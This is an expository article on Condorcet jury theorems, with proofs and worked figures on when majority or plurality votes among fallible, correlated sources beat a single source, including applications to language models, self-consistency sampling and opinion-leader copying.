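# Condorcet jury theorems and correlated errors: when pooling fallible sources beats a single source

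## What it means to pool fallible sources

A jury theorem is a mathematical result about how often a group gets the right answer by voting, given how often its members are right and how often they make the same mistakes. The French mathematician and philosopher Marquis de Condorcet published the oldest one in 1785. It gives conditions under which a majority is more reliable than a single voter and becomes more reliable as voters join. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), political theorists use such theorems to argue that democracies can decide well, and economists and computer scientists also work on them. The same reasoning applies wherever someone combines many imperfect judgments into one, a recent example being language models, which learn from the writing of millions of people.

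Suppose a hundred people each write down the author of the Sherlock Holmes stories. Forty write Conan Doyle, and the other sixty give various wrong names, such as Agatha Christie and Dickens, none of which gets more than seven votes. The same people then write down the capital of Australia. Forty write Canberra, fifty-five Sydney and five Melbourne. On either question, a person picked at random has a 40% chance of being right. But the most common answer is right on the first question and wrong on the second, because the wrong answers to the first are spread over many names, while most of the wrong answers to the second are Sydney.

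Those counts are invented, but real ones can be similar. For *The Spanish General Knowledge Norms*, Duñabeitia, Griffin and colleagues (2016) asked 294 students at two Spanish universities 132 questions. For each one, students typed a one-word answer or a code for "I don't know". When asked who wrote the Sherlock Holmes stories, seven students answered Holmes and seven answered Shakespeare. These were the most common wrong answers, so eight correct answers would have won the count. When asked which country's currency is the yen, 134 students answered Japan and 133 answered China, so China would have won if one student had switched from Japan to China.

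The phone quiz HQ Trivia asked its players to name Australia's capital, and about 1.1 million got it wrong while 251,000 got it right, according to Press Start's *HQ Trivia Asked An Australian Question And Nobody Knew The Answer* (2018). Canberra drew fewer votes than any other option, so blind guessing would have done better. Adding another million players of the same kind would probably not have helped.

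### Terms

Here, a *source* is anything that gives a judgment that can be right or wrong, such as a voter, a witness, the writer of a web page, or a model. The sources do not have to cast ballots. According to *Majority rules*, a paper on how well people aggregate opinions, Condorcet's result applies whenever several informants state their opinions on a question with two answers, provided the theorem's conditions hold.

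An answer has a *majority* if it gets more than half of the votes and a *plurality* if it gets more votes than any other answer. Conan Doyle, with 40 of 100 votes, has a plurality but no majority; Sydney has both. When there are only two possible answers, the distinction disappears (ties aside), and much of the theory deals with this case. When there are more, the correct answer can win a plurality with less than half of the votes, since it only has to beat the most popular mistake. The share it needs depends on how popular that mistake is. In a set of American norms, 30% of people gave Baghdad as the capital of Afghanistan, according to Discover's *How USA General Knowledge Has Changed, 1980*. Kabul would need more than 30% to win there, whereas Conan Doyle needed less than 3% in Spain.

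*Competence* is the probability that a source is right. It comes in two versions, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them. *Specific competence* is the probability of being right on one question or one type of question. *General competence* is the probability of being right over all the questions that might come up, which makes it an average of the specific competences, each weighted by how often its type of question occurs:

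P(right) = Σ P(right | x) · P(x), where x runs over the types of question.

High average accuracy across questions can hide very low accuracy on one of them. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina and whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most were right about Columbia, but most were wrong about Philadelphia (the capital is Harrisburg), probably because all they could recall was that Philadelphia is a large, historic city in Pennsylvania. A *misleading question* is one, like the Philadelphia question, that the typical source is more likely to get wrong than right.

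*Independence* means that knowing whether one source is right does not change the probability that another is. This is a much stronger condition than the sources not having influenced each other. Suppose an examiner tosses a coin to choose between an easy question, which 90% of people get right, and a misleading one, which 20% get right. Ana and Ben answer the same question in separate rooms. At first, Ben has a 55% chance of being right. If we learn that Ana was wrong, the misleading question becomes eight times as likely as the easy one, and Ben's chance falls to about 28%. If we learn that she was right, his chance rises to about 77%. Ana and Ben did not influence each other, but they faced the same question, and a shared question is one of many common causes that can make people err together. Once we know which question it was, learning whether Ana was right does not change Ben's chance.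 So sources that are independent on each question can still be far from independent over a whole quiz.

Ana and Ben have *correlated errors*: their errors fall on the same questions more often than they would if they were independent. A *shared misconception* is one particular wrong answer that many sources give to the same question. If sixty people who do well on most other questions gave scattered wrong answers about Sherlock Holmes, their errors would be correlated without a shared misconception, and the correct answer would still win a plurality vote. It would lose if fifty-five people all answered Sydney to a question. On a yes-or-no question, everyone who errs gives the same wrong answer, so the two-answer theorems describe the harshest case. A researcher who records only how often two sources are wrong together can't tell whether a plurality vote would have produced the correct answer.

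People who hold a misconception are mostly no less confident than people who answer correctly. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* summarises experiments in which participants chose between two answers and rated their confidence. Confidence rose with the popularity of the answer, so when the popular answer was wrong, the people who chose it tended to be more confident than those who chose the right one. On the Philadelphia question, Prelec and colleagues found that the two camps were about equally confident, and the wrong answer still won when votes were weighted by confidence.

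### The average source, the best source and the pool

The claim that a crowd is wiser than an individual is ambiguous until we know whether the individual is the average source or the best one. The crowd's pooled answer is the winner of the vote or, for quantities, usually the average of the estimates. If three independent sources answer yes-or-no questions, and one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% each, their average accuracy is 70%. A majority vote is right 79% of the time, so it is more accurate than the average source but less accurate than the best source alone.

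In a crowdsourcing study, *Calorie Estimation From Pictures of Food*, the average participant estimated calories correctly for 5.15 of 20 items, and the pooled estimates were right for 7. That is a 36% improvement, but the crowd was still wrong on 13 items, and these figures don't show whether the best participant got more than 7 right. The average of ten people's guesses was no less accurate than the average of a thousand people's. We would expect that if most of the remaining error were common to everybody, because averaging cancels only the part of the error that differs from person to person, and ten people are apparently enough for that.

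In the most frequently quoted success of pooling, a 1987 experiment, 56 students guessed the number of jelly beans in a jar. Their average guess was 871, and the true count was 850. Only one student came closer, according to Scientific American's *Hive Mind*. The average easily beat the typical student, and its loss to the best one should not count for much. Whoever comes closest on a single jar may just have been lucky, and the result doesn't show how to tell beforehand which student to ask. The best source is a useful comparison only if "best" means most accurate over many questions.

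Pooling can also do worse than the average source. Prelec and colleagues asked art professionals to judge the market price of twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly placing the price above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, and one who does not recognise a work may sensibly rely on that knowledge, but a vote then counts it once for every member of the panel. In simulations from the same paper, individuals who were right 75% of the time produced majorities that were right 86% of the time. This improvement is the ordinary benefit of pooling, but it is an average over many simulated questions, including some on which the majority was wrong.

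### A fact that does not depend on the vote

These accuracies are meaningful only if there is a right answer. In their survey chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the existence of an objectively correct alternative as the main metaphysical assumption behind the theorems. The answer must also be fixed before anyone votes, so that the group's size, discussion and voting rule don't affect it. For example, Conan Doyle wrote the Sherlock Holmes stories regardless of what the hundred people think. If we instead ask them which name most of them will write down, the majority cannot be wrong, because the vote makes the answer true, and there is nothing for a jury theorem to explain.

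The fact being judged can be abstract or lie in the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of logicians who vote on whether an argument is valid and climate experts who predict the average temperature in 2100. Harder cases are a parliament's vote on the health budget, where the right answer depends partly on what is valuable, and judgments of taste, where there may be no right answer. Some critics reject applying the theorems to politics on this ground. The usual reply is that the theorems can apply even if a society constructs its moral facts, provided that it does so before the vote. A more practical problem is that voters may be answering different questions. In a presidential election, some may be judging which candidate would best serve the public good and others which would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and then it is unclear what a correct result would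 be.

Experimenters can avoid these problems by asking questions with known answers, such as state capitals or the market price of a painting. This is reasonable, but it reveals little about how well pooling works for value judgments.

### Where language models come in

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of human text, so on a question that many people have answered in writing, it learns roughly how often writers give each answer. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact version of this result for an ideal case. With unlimited data, and with every source equally likely to answer every question, the model's distribution of answers is the average of the sources' distributions, known as the *mixture*. A setting called *temperature* then controls how the model picks an answer. At temperature 1 it samples from the mixture; near 0 it gives the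 *mode*, the single most probable answer. A model trained on the hundred people above would name Conan Doyle 40% of the time at temperature 1 and every time near 0. It would also name Canberra 40% of the time at temperature 1, but never near 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that a low temperature in effect takes a vote among the sources, so it has the strengths and weaknesses of voting. They use *transcendence* to mean that a model scores higher than every source that produced its training data. Their analysis leaves out the later tuning that turns such a model into a chatbot, which may change its answers. Written text also differs from a poll, because people who have never wondered about the capital of Australia probably do not write about it.

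### Kinds of evidence

If sources facing a yes-or-no question are independent and all have the same competence, above one half, Condorcet's conclusion follows by proof. No survey of actual voters could refute that proof, but a survey or an experiment can show that its premises fail, as the premise about competence does on the Philadelphia question, and how often they fail on questions of a given kind.

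A deployed language model also cannot be compared with its best source, because nobody can list its sources and grade each one. Researchers instead train small models on sources whose skill they have measured or set themselves, then check whether the model behaves as a vote among those sources would. By observing deployed models, they can establish that the models repeat a popular misconception, or that several fail on the same questions, but observation alone cannot trace the failure to the writers the models learned from. Researchers also test methods for finding the right answer when most of a crowd is wrong, to learn whether the crowd's answers still contain enough information to recover it.

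## Proofs for independent voters

Condorcet stated his theorem in his *Essay on the Application of Analysis to the Probability of Majority Decisions* (1785). According to the encyclopedia entry *Condorcet, Marquis de (1743–1794)*, he wanted to find the conditions that adequately guarantee that the majority decision of an assembly or a court is true. Scholars largely forgot the theorem after his death, until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered his work in 1958. Condorcet's text does not follow modern mathematics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the usual statement of the theorem comes from later authors.

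In that statement, an odd number *n* of voters answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and wrong with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. The majority is right if at least *m* = (*n* + 1)/2 voters are right. The probability that exactly *h* of them are right is C(*n*, *h*) *p*^*h* *q*^(*n*−*h*), where C(*n*, *h*) is the number of ways to choose *h* voters out of *n*. Adding up the cases in which the majority is right gives

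P(*n*) = Σ C(*n*, *h*) *p*^*h* *q*^(*n*−*h*), summed from *h* = *m* to *h* = *n*.

For three voters with competence 0.6, the probability that the majority is correct is P(3) = 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. By the theorem, if *p* is above one half and below 1, P(*n*) rises whenever two voters join and approaches 1 as the group grows.

### The two proofs

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the first conclusion, that larger groups do better, as the harder one to prove. But it can be proved briefly by considering when two added voters change the result.

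Take a group of *n* = 2*k* + 1 voters and add two. If the original group had a lead of three votes or more, the newcomers can't overturn it. They matter only if the lead was a single vote and both of them vote against it. This can happen in two ways:

- *k* of the original voters were right and *k* + 1 were wrong, and both newcomers are right. A wrong result becomes right, with probability C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* *q*^(*k*+1) × *p*².
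- *k* + 1 were right and *k* were wrong, and both newcomers are wrong. A right result becomes wrong, with probability C(*n*, *k*) *p*^(*k*+1) *q*^*k* × *q*².

Subtracting the loss from the gain leaves

P(*n* + 2) − P(*n*) = C(*n*, *k*) (*pq*)^(*k*+1) (*p* − *q*).

Every factor on the right is positive except possibly *p* − *q*, which is positive exactly when *p* is above one half, and this proves the first conclusion. The formula also gives the gain from adding two voters. At competence 0.6, going from one voter to three adds 0.048, and going from three to five adds about 0.035. The gains shrink because a larger group is less often within one vote of a tie.

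Voters have to be added in pairs for each addition to make an odd-sized group more accurate. If a coin toss settles ties, adding a fourth voter to a group of three does not improve its accuracy, because the extra vote is as likely to correct a wrong result as to spoil a right one.

The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes approaches *p* as the number of independent votes grows. This share has mean *p* and variance *pq*/*n*. The majority is wrong only if the share falls below *p* by at least *p* − ½. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, the probability of this is at most *pq* / (*n*(*p* − ½)²). This bound goes to zero as *n* grows, so P(*n*) goes to 1.

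| Number of voters | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence 0.6 | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 | 0.979 |
| Competence 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.317 | 0.247 | 0.021 |

How quickly a group becomes reliable as it grows depends heavily on how much better than chance its members are. Under a sharper bound than Chebyshev's, the probability of a wrong majority is at most (4*pq*)^(*n*/2). This bound halves with about every 34 voters added at competence 0.6, but with about every 3,500 at 0.51. An edge over chance one-tenth as large therefore requires roughly a hundred times as many voters. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that 101 voters with competence 0.51 produce a correct majority 58% of the time, and 1,001 do so 73.7% of the time.

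### Competence below one half

The lower row of the table is the upper row subtracted from 1, because the algebra doesn't depend on which answer we label as right. If each voter is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is wrong 97.9% of the time. Each added pair of voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong, so the best group is a single voter. If each voter is right exactly half the time, group size makes no difference.

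In a very large group, then, whether the majority is right depends almost entirely on whether the voters' competence is above or below one half. With a million independent voters, the majority will practically always be right if each has competence 0.51 and practically always be wrong if each has competence 0.49. The philosopher Gerald Gaus, whom List and Goodin cite, objects to democratic uses of the theorem because he sees no reason to think that people are generally more likely than not to be right. The theorem assumes competence above one half, so it can't be used to answer his objection.

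The vote count alone can't show whether average competence is above or below one half. As Goodin points out in a later article, if 60% of a large electorate support one proposition and 40% the other, average competence must be about 0.60 or about 0.40, but the count is the same in both cases. We need other evidence to know whether the 60% or the 40% are right.

In a technique called self-consistency, a developer asks one language model the same question many times and takes the majority answer. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that the theorem's premises hold exactly for that question if the prompt and settings stay fixed and the responses are independent draws that each reduce to one of two verdicts. More samples help if the model is right on 60% of its draws. If it is right on only 40%, they make the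 majority increasingly likely to be wrong, and the developer cannot tell from the pattern of agreement which case applies. The draws are independent in both cases, but they all come from one model, so taking more of them cannot add knowledge the model lacks.

### Unequal competence

No real group consists of equally competent voters. If we let competence vary, the second conclusion survives fairly well and the first does not.

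Suppose voter *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ, and the average of these probabilities approaches some value above one half as the group grows. The expected share of correct votes is then that average, and its variance is at most 1/(4*n*), so the earlier argument still applies and majority accuracy tends to 1, even if many individual voters are right less than half the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits versions of this result to several authors. The result concerns only the limit and does not imply that adding voters always improves accuracy, or that a small group is accurate. For example, if one voter is always right and two are each right 26% of the time, their average competence is just over one half, but the majority is right only when at least one of the two weak voters is, which happens about 45% of the time.

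Adding weaker voters can make a majority vote less accurate than its strongest voter alone, even if all of them are better than chance. The source who was right 90% of the time, for example, did better alone than in a vote with two who were right 60% of the time. The two weaker sources turn a right result into a wrong one when the expert is right and both of them are wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4² = 0.144. They turn a wrong result into a right one with probability only 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036. To improve on the expert alone, each would need a competence above 0.75.

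The majority's accuracy may also fail to approach 1 if each added voter is weaker than the last. Suppose the first voter has competence 0.9, the second 0.7, the third 0.6 and so on, with the excess over one half halving each time. However many vote, the expected lead for the right answer never exceeds 1.6 votes. Chance variation in the lead grows with the square root of the number of voters, and with 10,000 of them it is around 100 votes. The majority therefore ends up hardly more accurate than a coin toss, even though every voter is better than chance. The economist Jacob Paroush drew attention to this possibility in 1998 and showed that it cannot occur if every voter's competence is at least some fixed value above one half, such as 0.51.

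All of this assumes that the group grows by adding people from a list ranked from best to worst. If a lottery picks the members from a large pool instead, each member is right with the pool's average probability. Larger groups then do better again, provided that average is above one half, because the added members are no worse on average than the existing ones. A hospital that asks its best radiologist first and then works down the list can therefore lose accuracy by asking more of them, but polling randomly chosen radiologists avoids this problem.

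### Weights for known competence

If we know that some voters are more accurate than others, counting every vote equally wastes that information. For each possible pattern of votes, the best rule picks the answer that is more likely to be correct.

Let the answers be A and B, equally likely to be correct before anyone votes, and let each voter be equally reliable whichever of them is true. Suppose some voters choose A and the rest choose B. If A is correct, the probability of seeing this pattern is the product of *p*ᵢ over the voters for A, times the product of (1 − *p*ᵢ) over the voters for B. If B is correct, the roles are reversed. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds in favour of A:

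odds(A) = Π *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) over voters for A ÷ Π *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) over voters for B.

We should choose A if this is more than 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the rule becomes a weighted vote in which voter *i* has the weight

*w*ᵢ = log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)).

No other rule can be right more often than this weighted vote, because it picks the likelier answer for every pattern of votes. If one answer was more likely before the vote, its prior log-odds are added to the sum once. A voter who is right half the time gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, since their vote is evidence for the other answer.

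Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a group of two experts, each right 90% of the time, and three other members, each right 60% of the time. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either expert alone. Weighting each vote by the natural log of the voter's odds of being right raises this to 92.7%. Each expert then has a weight of 2.20 and each other member 0.41, so the experts decide the outcome when they agree, and the majority of the other three decides it when they disagree.

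A small change in one person's competence can change the best rule. For three voters with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the third voter's weight exceeds the sum of the other two, so the group should follow the third voter. If the first voter improves from 0.55 to 0.65, any two voters outweigh the remaining one, and the best rule is a simple majority. Each voter's weight depends only on that voter's own competence, but its influence on the result depends on who else is in the group. Two voters at 0.75 each have exactly half the log-odds of the expert from the last section, which is why they stopped doing harm at that level of competence.

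The practical difficulty is that each voter's competence must be known. Shapley and Grofman suggest estimating it from a track record, which can work for people who sit exams or forecast whether the price of gold will rise. Where no record exists, weighted votes can give worse results than equal votes. The weights are also sensitive near the top of the scale. Someone who is right 99.9% of the time should get 1.5 times the weight of someone who is right 99% of the time, but it takes thousands of graded answers to tell the two apart. The political philosopher David Estlund makes a related point about government by experts. He grants that some citizens are more competent than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightly object. Some methods estimate competence from the votes alone, but they are subject to the ambiguity that Goodin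 describes.

### What the margin shows

If all voters are equally competent, their weights are equal, and the votes for A and for B cancel one against one. Only the margin is left. When the winning side is ahead by *d* votes, the odds that it is right are

(*p*/(1 − *p*))^*d*.

When voters with *p* = 0.7 split 8 to 6, the odds that the majority is right are (0.7/0.3)² = 5.44 to 1, a probability of 0.845. A panel of fourteen such voters is right 93.8% of the time on average (with a coin toss for ties), but that average includes many votes with wider margins. It is therefore rational to become less sure of the majority after seeing an 8 to 6 split. Sasahara and colleagues, who give this example, make the point about people who consult several AI systems, whose loss of trust after a narrow split can look like a mistake.

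Oddly, the formula makes votes of 2 to 0, 8 to 6 and 5,001 to 4,999 equally good evidence. That is correct if we are certain that *p* is 0.7. But ten thousand independent voters with that competence should split about 7,000 to 3,000, and they would almost never come close to a tie by chance. A 5,001 to 4,999 split should therefore lead us to conclude that the assumptions are wrong and that the formula doesn't apply. A vote of 14 to 0 would make the odds about 140,000 to 1, but that figure is credible only if there is good reason to think that the voters have no fault in common.

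Reasoning from margins can also give voters a motive to misreport. Consider nine jurors who each lean towards guilt 90% of the time when the defendant is guilty, but also 40% of the time when the defendant is innocent. A juror's vote matters only if the other eight split 4 to 4, and if they vote as they lean, that split is about fifty times as likely with an innocent defendant as with a guilty one. So a juror who leans towards guilt but wants only the correct verdict should vote to acquit. If all nine reason this way, they acquit every defendant. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks raised this problem in 1996, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the general finding is that honest voting by everyone is not an equilibrium unless the designer of the vote adjusts the rule to suit. In a large group, the chance of casting the deciding vote is so small that even a slight preference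 for honesty would outweigh the motive to misreport.

### More than two answers

With three or more possible answers, a voter who is right less than half of the time can still be useful. List and Goodin prove a version of the theorem for plurality voting. If voters choose independently and with the same probabilities, and each is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one, then the correct answer is more likely than any other to win the plurality. Its probability of winning tends to 1 as the number of voters grows.

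The proof of the first part pairs up the possible results. Suppose a wrong answer wins with 25 votes, the correct one gets 20, and the other votes go elsewhere. Swapping the two totals gives a result in which the correct answer wins with 25. This result is more probable because five votes have moved from a less likely choice to a more likely one. Every possible win for the wrong answer has a more probable partner of this kind, so the correct answer is more likely to win. The second part again follows from the law of large numbers, because each answer's share of the vote settles near its probability, and the correct answer has the highest probability.

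If each voter chooses the correct answer with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong answers with probability 0.3, the correct answer wins outright 66.6% of the time with 51 voters, even though each voter is wrong 60% of the time. With a thousand voters, its expected lead over either rival is 100 votes, and chance typically moves that lead by only about 26, so the correct answer almost always wins.

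The figures below, from List and Goodin, give the probability that the correct answer wins outright. The first number in each row is a voter's probability of choosing the correct answer.

| Probabilities of the answers | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.834 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.512 | 0.770 | 0.873 | 0.980 |
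| 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.360 | 0.653 | 0.812 | 0.980 |

Voters in the first two rows are equally competent, but the most popular mistake is less popular in the second row, and 101 voters do much better there. With 301 voters, the group in the third row also beats the one in the first, although its members are right less often. The pool's accuracy depends on the gap between the correct answer and its strongest rival. The Conan Doyle question, with 40% for the correct answer and at most 7% for any other name, is far easier than any case in the table. The Canberra question, with 40% for Canberra and 55% for Sydney, does not meet the requirement, and by the same mathematics the probability that Sydney wins approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

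Under the first part of the theorem, the correct answer is more likely to win than any other answer, but it may still be unlikely to win. For example, if each voter picks the correct answer with probability 0.34 and each of two wrong answers with probability 0.33, the correct answer wins outright less than half of the time in a group of 1,001 voters.

A plurality vote also counts only first choices. List and Goodin compare it with rules that use each voter's full ranking, such as the Borda count, which awards points by position. They conclude that the choice of rule matters little for accuracy once an electorate is reasonably large. This seems to slightly understate plurality's disadvantage. In the 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 case with 51 voters, the Borda count selects the correct answer 76.0% of the time, against 66.6% for plurality. The Coombs rule, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the most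 last places, reaches 77.5%. These figures depend on how List and Goodin generate the rankings, since a voter's first-choice probabilities don't determine the rest of the ranking. But it makes sense that second choices should carry some information when first choices are wrong more than half the time.

### Disagreement in an ideal panel

People who consult several sources often take disagreement among them as a sign that something has gone wrong. Sasahara and colleagues show that even a panel that satisfies all of Condorcet's premises will almost always disagree if it is large enough. They call a panel visibly divided when at least two members are on each side, and for *K* independent members the probability of that is

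1 − *q*^(*K*−1)(*Kp* + *q*) − *p*^(*K*−1)(*Kq* + *p*).

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one member is right and that at most one is wrong. Both approach zero as *K* grows, so visible division becomes nearly certain at any competence below 100%. Twenty members who are each right 90% of the time form a correct majority in more than 99.999% of cases and are visibly divided in about 61%.

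Twenty people who each err 10% of the time will make two errors between them on average, which is enough to divide the panel. As the panel grows, the share of dissenters settles near *q*, the individual error rate. The theorem requires only that errors stay in the minority. A panel of fourteen members at *p* = 0.7 is visibly divided about 95% of the time, and the majority is right in about 93% of those cases. Constant agreement in such a panel would be more surprising than division, and possibly a symptom of correlated errors.

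Sasahara and colleagues also compare how quickly division and a correct majority become certain as the panel grows. The probability that the panel is not visibly divided shrinks roughly like *p*^*K*, and the probability that the majority is wrong shrinks roughly like (4*pq*)^(*K*/2). The two rates are equal when *p*² = 4*pq*, which gives *p* = 4/5. Below that competence, a large enough panel is more likely to be visibly divided than to be right; at 0.7 this first happens with fourteen members, and at 0.6 with six. At 0.8 and above it never happens. A panel can be both divided and right, however, and one below the boundary still becomes more accurate as it grows. Sasahara and colleagues leave to future experiments whether people react differently to panels on either side of the boundary.

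They also give an example that shows the limits of these formulas. Fourteen voters who are each right with probability 0.7 on every question form a correct majority 93.8% of the time. If instead half of the questions are easy, with competence 0.89, and half are hard, with competence 0.51, average competence is still 0.7. But the majority is right only 76.5% of the time, because it gets almost all of the easy questions right and just 53% of the hard ones. Like Ana and Ben, the voters are independent on each question but not across the whole set.

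## Proofs for correlated votes

When votes are correlated, the benefit of adding more of them has a limit, which a short calculation gives. Suppose *N* sources answer yes-or-no questions, each with competence *p*, and let *q* = 1 − *p* as before. A vote counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so its variance is *pq*. The correlation ρ between two votes is their covariance divided by *pq*. It is 0 if the votes are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. As with Ana and Ben, ρ can be positive even if the sources have never influenced each other.

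A correlation that hardly anyone would notice between two colleagues can matter a great deal in a large group. For example, at *p* = 0.6 and ρ = 0.04, learning that one source is right raises another's chance of being right from 60% to 61.6%, and learning that it is wrong lowers that chance to 57.6%.

### The effective number of votes

The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here there are *N* variances of *pq* and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρ*pq*. The share of correct votes is the sum divided by *N*, so its variance is the total divided by *N*²:

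variance of the share = *pq*(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N* = *pq*(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

At ρ = 0 this variance is *pq*/*N*, which falls to zero as *N* grows, the fact used in the law of large numbers argument for independent voters. If ρ is positive, adding sources shrinks only the term divided by *N*, so the variance approaches *pq*ρ instead of zero.

The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes whose share would vary equally much. Setting *pq*/*n* equal to the variance above and solving for *n* gives

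effective number = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

which approaches 1/ρ as *N* grows and never exceeds it.

| Correlation | 10 sources | 100 sources | 1,000 sources | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.04 | 7.4 | 20.2 | 24.4 | 25 |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.30 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.3, ten sources already provide most of the steadiness that any number could.

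### Estimates of quantities

The same algebra applies when sources estimate a number and the pool is their average. Suppose each estimate equals the true value plus a bias *b* that all sources share, plus an error that averages zero, has variance σ², and has correlation ρ with every other source's error. The expected squared error of the average is then

*b*² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

Suppose people guess the number of beans in a jar. Their guesses share a bias of 20 beans, each has a standard deviation of 100 beans (a variance of 10,000), and the correlation between any two is 0.1. The root-mean-square error is 102 beans for one guesser, 48 for the average of ten and 38 for the average of a thousand. As the number of guessers grows, the error approaches about 37 beans.

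The two shared terms can't be told apart on a single jar, but anyone with a record of past jars can correct for the bias. It is the same every time, as when people underestimate every jar by 20 beans. The correlated error changes from jar to jar, so if one jar's odd shape makes everyone guess high and the next makes everyone guess low, the record doesn't show which to expect.

### Copying an opinion leader

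The variance formula doesn't explain why votes are correlated. In a well-known model from *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989), they are correlated because voters copy. *13 theorems in search of truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) had already introduced a symbol for the probability that a voter sides with an "opinion leader".

The leader is right with probability *p*. Each follower copies the leader with probability *r* and otherwise judges alone, also with competence *p*. The leader has no vote. There are two cases:

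- If the leader is right, each follower is right with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, which is more than *p*.
- If the leader is wrong, a follower can be right only by judging alone, which has probability (1 − *r*)*p*.

Given the leader's opinion, the followers vote independently, so in a large crowd the share of correct votes settles near one of these two values. If *p* is above one half, the crowd is always right in the limit when the leader is right. It overrules a mistaken leader only if (1 − *r*)*p* exceeds one half, that is, if *r* is below 1 − 1/(2*p*). This threshold is 1/6 at *p* = 0.6 and only 0.44 at *p* = 0.9, and it never exceeds one half, however competent the voters are.

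Suppose *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.2, so that followers judge for themselves four times out of five. As the crowd grows, the share of correct votes approaches 68% when the leader is right and 48% when the leader is wrong. In the limit, the majority's verdict therefore matches the leader's and is right 60% of the time. The table shows how the majority's accuracy changes with the size of the crowd.

| Number of followers | 1 | 11 | 41 | 101 | 1,001 | 10,001 |
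|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy, *r* = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Majority accuracy, no copying | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.98 | >0.99 | >0.99 |

The crowd improves as it grows, up to about forty followers. When the leader is mistaken, the correct answer's expected share of the vote is only 48%, but in a small crowd it often wins a majority by chance. This happens less often as the crowd grows, so a mistaken leader prevails more reliably.

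Below the threshold, the crowd approaches certainty, but slowly. At *r* = 0.1, it takes about 200 followers to be right 95% of the time, compared with about 65 independent voters. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, prove a guarantee that covers any number of answers, followers of unequal competence and a leader of any quality. In this case it requires more followers, about 940, because it must hold even if the leader is always wrong.

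Their threshold for more than two answers depends on Δ, the probability that an average follower, judging alone, picks the correct answer minus the probability that they pick the most popular wrong one. The crowd withstands any leader if *r* is below Δ/(1 + Δ). On the Conan Doyle question, Δ is 0.40 − 0.07 = 0.33, so the crowd could withstand almost a quarter of its members copying a leader who picks Agatha Christie. A crowd with a competence of 0.6 on a yes-or-no question can withstand only a sixth, although its members are right more often.

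### Better leaders

A leader can make individuals and small committees more accurate but a very large electorate less accurate. Suppose the leader is now right 90% of the time, while the followers still have competence 0.6 and copy with probability 0.2. Each follower's competence rises to 0.66, and three followers reach a correct majority 73% of the time, compared with 65% for three people who ignore the leader. As the number of followers grows, however, the majority's accuracy approaches 90%, whereas without the leader it would approach 100%. This is because whether a very large crowd can overrule a mistaken leader depends on *r* and *p*, not on how often the leader is mistaken.

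This may explain why writers on the subject seem to disagree. Pivato (2017) reports in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* that Estlund showed opinion leaders can improve a majority's reliability under certain conditions. *Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) warns that Condorcet's theorem can fail if the leader's opinions are reliable. In the model above, a leader's reliability does no damage by itself, but it gives people a good reason to copy the leader, and the damage begins once *r* passes the threshold.

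Having several leaders helps only if the voting rule doesn't let one of them decide every outcome. Suppose 100 people form blocs of 60, 20 and 20, each bloc votes as its leader does, and the leaders are independent with competence 0.6. In a direct vote the large bloc always wins, so the group is right 60% of the time. If each bloc casts a single vote, accuracy rises to 64.8%, the same as for three independent voters. Pivato credits the game theorist Guillermo Owen with the general point that an indirect vote, such as an electoral college, can beat a direct one when voters are correlated within groups.

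### What the effective number leaves out

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, derives the correlation between followers' votes in the leader model, so that results from one way of modelling dependence can be carried over to another. When the leader and the followers are equally competent, the correlation between two followers' votes is exactly *r*², because they share a cause of error only if both copy the leader, which has probability *r*². At *r* = 0.2 the correlation is 0.04, the value that seemed negligible between two colleagues.

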